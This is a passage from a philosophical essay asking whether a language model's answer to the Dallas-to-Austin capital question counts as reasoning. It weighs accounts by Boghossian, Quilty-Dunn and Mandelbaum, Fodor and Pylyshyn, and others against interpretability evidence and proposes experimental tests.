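This is a good reply, but the small networks trained on invented facts show what evidence it needs. The ordinary 8-layer network could combine its first result with a second fact only if it had been trained to use that fact as a second step, so its operation was hardly general. The looped network didn't have this limit, so the case for calling its operation general is much stronger.

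### Neither an inference nor an association

Even if the step from Texas to Austin is not an inference by this standard, it need not be an association. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum add that associative links ideally work equally well in both directions, and *Non-Inferential Transitions* defends the stronger claim that they are perfectly symmetric. The reversal curse shows that facts stored in language models usually aren't symmetric.

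A stored fact with this limitation fails the symmetry condition, so it is not an association in the strict sense. A direct link between Dallas and Austin might be one, since the two names presumably appear in both orders on many web pages. Mazzone (2021), in *An associative account of inferences*, points out that "association" has several meanings, and that anyone who denies that inference is mere association should specify which one they mean. Anyone who says that language models work by association should also specify the meaning.

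The step from Texas to Austin may be a third kind of process, a one-way routine tied to particular content. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum allow for a third kind, since they mention processes in early perception that follow rules but are neither associations nor inferences.

Their test of responsiveness to evidence also applies to models. Editing a stored fact is the counterpart of learning that bananas are red. Answers that depend on the edited fact usually changed to match it after Shi's special training method, but they often don't when a model is simply trained on text stating the new fact.

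Extinction would be a further test. Suppose researchers trained an open model on many texts that mention Dallas without Austin, and as many that mention Austin without Dallas. This should weaken a direct link between the cities much more than the route through Texas, because none of the texts would count against Dallas being in Texas or Austin being its capital.

Another approach, suggested by an older experiment on people, is to find cases where association and inference predict opposite results. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum describe a student who endures humiliating rituals to join a fraternity and ends up liking it more than a student who joined without them. Association predicts that the student would connect the bad feelings with the fraternity and like it less. The usual explanation is that the student infers that the group must be excellent, since otherwise joining it would have been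 stupid. A similar test for a language model could ask for the capital of the state containing Buffalo, because Albany is not the city most strongly associated with New York. A right answer would show that the model did not simply follow the strongest link, though additive recall could still produce it.

### Taking the premises to support the conclusion

Boghossian (2014) sets a higher standard. He uses "inference" to mean reasoning with beliefs, and he is interested in reasoning as something a person does. One belief can cause another without any reasoning, as when the thought of Dallas brings Austin to mind because you once drove from one to the other. He excludes such cases with the Taking Condition, under which you infer a conclusion only if you take your premises to support it and draw it for that reason.

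The main difficulty is to explain what "taking" is. Suppose it is an additional belief, such as the following:

If Dallas is in Texas, and the capital of Texas is Austin, then the capital of the state containing Dallas is Austin.

You now have three beliefs to reason from. By the Taking Condition, you must take these three to support the conclusion, which requires a fourth belief that links them to it. You then need a fifth, and so on without end. Lewis Carroll published this kind of regress in 1895. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum conclude from it that a mind must use some rules without representing them.

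Boghossian agrees that taking can't always be an explicit belief. He concludes that following a rule is a basic relation between a thinker and a rule that we cannot analyse in other terms. Wright (2012) agrees with Boghossian that placing the process below awareness doesn't help as long as we keep the Taking Condition, and his solution is to drop the condition. Smithies, in *Inference Without the Taking Condition*, argues that the condition can't account for all the knowledge we seem to gain by inference and that we can understand inference without it, but doesn't claim that the condition is incoherent.

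Others propose something weaker than a belief. *Metacognition of inferential transitions* proposes a feeling that the conclusion follows, similar to the feelings that help people monitor many of their mental processes. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum think that having a rule built into one's mind is enough for implicit taking, and that explicit taking is a disposition to endorse the transition.

The Dallas answer can meet Boghossian's own version only if language models have beliefs. Millière and Buckner (2026) report in *The Philosophy of Language Models* that philosophers disagree about whether they do, and note that models without beliefs can't reason on accounts like his. Even if Haiku has beliefs, its answer may not qualify, because the researchers who traced it identified nothing that represents one fact as supporting another.

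Researchers could apply the version based on feelings by looking for an internal signal that differs between answers that follow and answers that don't, and checking whether it affects the model's output. Haiku has distantly related features that distinguish familiar subjects from unfamiliar ones, which Lindsey and colleagues call primitive "metacognitive" circuits. But recognising the name "Dallas" is different from detecting that "Austin" follows from two facts.

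The requirement that a model be disposed to endorse the inference is much easier to meet, and perhaps too easy. Most current models would surely agree, if asked, that "Austin" follows from the two facts. But they would agree just as readily if they had memorised the answer, because the endorsement comes from a separate computation on a new prompt. Written reasoning has a similar weakness. Millière and Buckner cite evidence that whether a model's written steps are valid can have surprisingly little to do with whether its final answer is right.

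The regress also weakens one objection to counting the Dallas answer as reasoning. If people must follow some rules without representing them, we can't deny that the answer is reasoning merely because Haiku never represents the rule that links its two facts.

### Systematicity

In 1988 Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn raised a different challenge for neural networks. As Millière and Buckner explain, it rests on systematicity, the fact that people with certain mental abilities also have related ones. For example, anyone who can understand "Jerry loves Paul" can also understand "Paul loves Jerry". The classic explanation is that people build both thoughts from the same parts by the same rules. Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that neural networks either lack systematicity or achieve it only by implementing a traditional symbol-processing system.

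Systematicity here means that a model that can combine two linked facts should also be able to combine any others of the same form that it knows. Models fall far short of this when they answer without writing out the intermediate step. Answering this way, GPT-4o usually combined facts it knew when the bridge entity was a country, but rarely when it was a year.

The gap might come from obstacles to using a general ability. People who understand multiplication still make mistakes with large numbers in their heads, and Millière and Buckner warn that poor performance doesn't always mean a lack of competence. A model might have a general procedure for combining facts but, when the bridge entity is a year, retrieve it too late to use the procedure. With written steps, GPT-4o did well with both kinds of bridge entity. It can link facts fairly systematically in writing, but does so inconsistently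 without written steps.

According to Millière and Buckner, ordinary transformers tested on artificial languages were almost perfect at using familiar words in new combinations within familiar structures. They failed almost completely when the structures were new, for example when phrases were nested more deeply than in training, though later work traced some of these failures to quirks in the tests. The results suggest that adding another hop is harder than replacing Dallas with El Paso, because an extra hop is like a new structure, while the replacement is like a new combination of words.

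The other half of the dilemma, that a network links facts by implementing a symbol system, is less of a threat because the network has still linked them. This would disappoint people who hoped that neural networks would offer a new theory of thought, but it would help anyone who wants to show that models can reason.

Millière and Buckner describe a transformer that comes close to this. It learned to find the value of a variable in short programs, where one line might set *a* to 5 and a later one might set *b* to *a*. Early in training it relied on shallow tricks, but it later developed a mechanism that follows the chain whatever the variables and values. They call this a clear case of computation that doesn't depend on content, while leaving open whether it is a bare inferential transition. The result shows that transformers can learn a general procedure. However, the prompt supplied the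 links, as it did for the two-hop network that Guo and colleagues trained, so the result doesn't show that transformers use such a procedure on stored facts.

### What each test would show

Some philosophers use a less demanding standard for reasoning. Millière and Buckner discuss accounts meant to cover animals, which reason using tools such as mental maps and practical rules of thumb, without sentence-like thoughts or formal logic. To meet such a standard, a language model would have to use procedures that generalise and respond to structure, instead of merely activating memorised input-output pairs.

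Four tests cover most of what these standards require.

| Test | Result that would pass | Evidence on stored facts |
|---|---|---|
| Causally active intermediate | Changing Texas changes the capital | Haiku passes. Similar swaps worked on 54–70% of questions in later Claude models |
| Sensitivity to order | "The mother of the father" and "the father of the mother" lead to different people, well ahead of other relatives | Not tested for Dallas, since its relations work in only one order |
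| Transfer to new entities | The model links facts about people or places it has just learned about | About 20% with one invented fact, and no better than chance with two in separate documents |
| Indifference to content | The model links known facts equally well on every subject | Fails, as the difference between countries and years shows |

Lindsey and colleagues' description of the Dallas answer requires the model to pass only the first test. The claim that the model applies a rule with variables, or makes a bare inferential transition, would require it to pass all four. Passing them wouldn't prove that its representations had the right structure, and none of the tests measures whether the model takes the premises to support the conclusion.

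The evidence is best for the first test. Millière and Buckner hold that a pattern in a network represents something only if it carries information about that thing and the network uses that information. The Texas features meet both requirements.

They also suggest testing whether correcting a model's representation corrects the mistake it seems to have caused. For example, a model might choose a plural verb because it has wrongly represented a singular subject as plural. Shi did much the same for linked facts, and fixed many wrong answers by inserting the right bridge entity. Those models were apparently using a wrong premise appropriately, which a purely memorised answer could not explain.

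### What the named positions claim

Lindsey and colleagues use "reasoning" in an undemanding sense, to mean that the answer depends on a chain of intermediate steps rather than a memorised completion. They even call the direct route from Dallas "shortcut" reasoning. Their evidence supports the claim that the model reasons in this sense, at least for the first step. It doesn't show that the second step is a lookup, so "two-step" would be misleading if taken to mean that the researchers traced two successive retrievals.

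Floridi and colleagues focus mainly on abduction, which is inferring a likely explanation, such as rain from a wet lawn. They argue that models reproduce the form of human explanations without weighing hypotheses or checking them against the world. They also claim, more broadly, that models produce text from learned associations. In their example, a model asked about the first person on the Moon replies "Neil Armstrong" because that is the most common continuation in its training text.

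That account doesn't extend easily to linked facts. GPT-4o answered some questions whose first entity and answer never appeared together in a huge collection of text, so it had no common continuation to reproduce. Floridi and colleagues acknowledge that models can recombine known pieces in new ways and that larger models do better on multi-hop questions. They still prefer to call this statistical inference, partly because it can be wrong. But abduction can be wrong too, and they count it as reasoning when people do it.

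The network computes the scores for "Austin" and "Houston" by a fixed procedure, though chance can affect which word the model then picks, so their description of the process as random also matters less than it seems to. Millière and Buckner identify a "redescription fallacy" in arguments that a model can't reason because it was trained to predict words. We can't infer how a model predicts words from the fact that it was trained to predict them.

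Floridi and colleagues make a stronger point when they note that slight changes to a problem can make a model fail, which is good evidence that it depends on familiar templates. They are also right that a model giving a latent answer cannot check it against the world. But they also say that such a model "proves nothing" and doesn't follow rules of logic. That was a strong claim in December 2025, and computer-checked proofs by AI have since refuted the first part of it, at least for models that write out their steps.

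Floridi and colleagues add that models lack contact with the things they write about, so a model predicts the word "fire" where a person would infer a real fire from smoke. This objection seems weak for the Dallas question, because someone who has never been to America and knows its geography only from books can still reason about state capitals. Floridi and colleagues could answer that such a person at least knows from experience what a city is, but it isn't obvious why that would be needed to work out that the answer is Austin.

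Beckmann and Queloz divide understanding into three kinds. Conceptual understanding connects different descriptions of one thing; for example, a Texas feature might respond to both "Texas" and "the Lone Star State". Factual understanding, which they also call state-of-the-world understanding, connects features in ways that match the world, such as the features for Dallas and Texas. Principled understanding replaces a collection of memorised facts with a compact procedure that generates them.

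Their main example of the third kind is a small transformer that learned to add on a loop of the numbers 0 to 112, where 55 + 71 = 13 because the count returns to 0 after 112. It first memorised its examples, then began to answer new sums correctly after about 10,000 passes through them. It had learned to treat each number as an angle and add by combining rotations, so it no longer needed a table of all 12,769 sums.

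You simply have to remember that the capital of Texas is Austin, since no principle implies it, but a principle does connect the two-hop answers to the single facts. By the standard of Beckmann and Queloz, we could credit the grokked network of Wang and colleagues with some understanding of that principle, since the network stopped relying on memorised two-hop answers. For Haiku, the Dallas trace clearly supports only the first two kinds of understanding.

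Beckmann and Queloz also stress that models contain a "motley mix" of mechanisms that vary widely in quality and run in parallel with little central control. They cite Merullo and colleagues (2025), who separated weights that matter for many inputs from those that matter for only a few. Removing the second group suppressed the models' ability to recite text word for word and answer questions from memory, but left their ability to reason logically and answer questions from a supplied text mostly intact. Recall and reasoning thus seem to depend on partly different weights. The Dallas question requires recalling facts and linking them, so it may draw on both groups.

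### Does a valid argument show a reasoning process?

An argument is a set of statements, whereas inference is something that happens in a thinker. Boghossian (2018) begins *Delimiting the Boundaries of Inference* with this distinction, which he credits to the philosopher Gilbert Harman. One argument for calling the model's answer reasoning is that it follows from two true premises, both of which the model knows, but this doesn't establish that the model inferred the answer from them.

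A better version relies on the pattern across many answers. If a model's answers keep matching what follows from its premises, even after someone changes the premises, the best explanation may be a process that mirrors the argument. This inference is reasonable, and it is roughly how we judge other people, whose brains we can't trace either. However, it depends entirely on changing the premises. An enormous table of memorised answers could match every valid argument about American cities, but it would fail if a premise placed Dallas in Georgia. Even if a model's answers did follow the changed premises, that would not rule out additive recall.

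### Does the shortcut disqualify the rest?

Haiku's direct link from Dallas to Austin might seem to weaken the case that it reasons. If that link alone would have produced "Austin", the steps through Texas seem unnecessary.

The route through Texas can contribute to the answer "Austin" even when the shortcut also supports it. Similarly, a juror might convict on two pieces of evidence, either of which would have been enough. Taking away either one alone wouldn't change the verdict, but it would be odd to conclude that the juror had reasoned from neither. The route through Texas would play no part in the answer only if it made no difference to the score of "Austin", and the swap experiments make that very unlikely.

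Beckmann and Queloz offer a stronger version of the objection. We can't tell from a right answer whether a sound mechanism or a shallow one produced it, and the shallow one may override the sound one in the next case. They point to the syllogism circuit, which other components can override when the content is implausible. This is a good reason not to trust a model just because researchers have found a reasoning-like circuit in it. But it is an objection to the model's reliability, and it doesn't show that the model isn't reasoning. A person whose good reasoning is overruled by prejudice has still reasoned, though we should be wary of their conclusion.

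### People recall such answers too

Many Texans would answer the Dallas question as quickly as Haiku does, and probably without thinking of Texas as a separate step. Defenders of the models argue that if this counts as reasoning in people, it should also count in models. They make a similar point about content effects, which both people and models show.

The comparison does rule out some bad objections. Speed can't disqualify a model if people infer unconsciously, and neither can an occasional shortcut. But it doesn't turn recall into reasoning. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum suggest that when people repeat an inference often enough, it can become an association that still feels like an inference. By their standard, the Texan who answers at once may have stopped inferring years ago. (The grokked network went the other way, from memorised answers to composition.)

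People also seem better protected against their shortcuts. In one study that Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum describe, people judged simple arguments either by whether the conclusion followed or by whether it was believable. They were faster and more accurate at judging logic, and an absurd conclusion, such as that a feather is heavy, hardly affected those judgments. Beckmann and Queloz add that people can notice a shortcut, override it and look for a simpler principle that covers more cases.

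The best reply is that this compares a person who has time to think with a model that has none. Someone who must answer instantly can't do much to override their first response either, and a model that writes a chain of thought can correct itself before it answers. A latent answer, which the model gives without writing out any steps, should be compared with what people blurt out. The difference is then a good deal smaller, but the case for calling the answer reasoning still has to rest on how the model produced it.

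### Is the dispute only about a word?

Since the standards differ so much, everyone could be right in their own sense. Millière and Buckner have some sympathy for this view. They think people who seem to disagree about reasoning may be trying to explain different things. They find the case that models reason tenuous on demanding accounts of reasoning, but see increasingly suggestive evidence for it on naturalistic ones.

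Part of the dispute does disappear in this way. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum ask what kind of process inference is, whether or not it justifies a belief. Boghossian works in a tradition of asking how a person comes to be justified in a conclusion. A process could interest one side and not the other without either being mistaken.

Without using the word "reasoning", we can still ask whether Texas helps cause the answer, whether the same machinery would handle a town the model learned about yesterday, and whether the answer would change if Dallas moved to Georgia. People who disagree about these questions expect different experimental results, whatever they call the process. The word also matters in practice, because someone who hears that a model "reasons" about geography will probably expect it to handle the unfamiliar town, and may rely on it accordingly.

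Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum think inference may be a natural kind, a category that scientists discover rather than choose. On their view, the mental transitions in people that respond to evidence are also the ones that follow logical rules, while associations do neither and run equally well in both directions. These properties are grouped differently in language models. Their stored links mostly run one way, like inferences, but depend on content, like associations, and respond to evidence only some of the time. A distinction that fits human minds well may therefore not settle whether a model's step from Texas to Austin is an inference, even when researchers know exactly how the model takes it.
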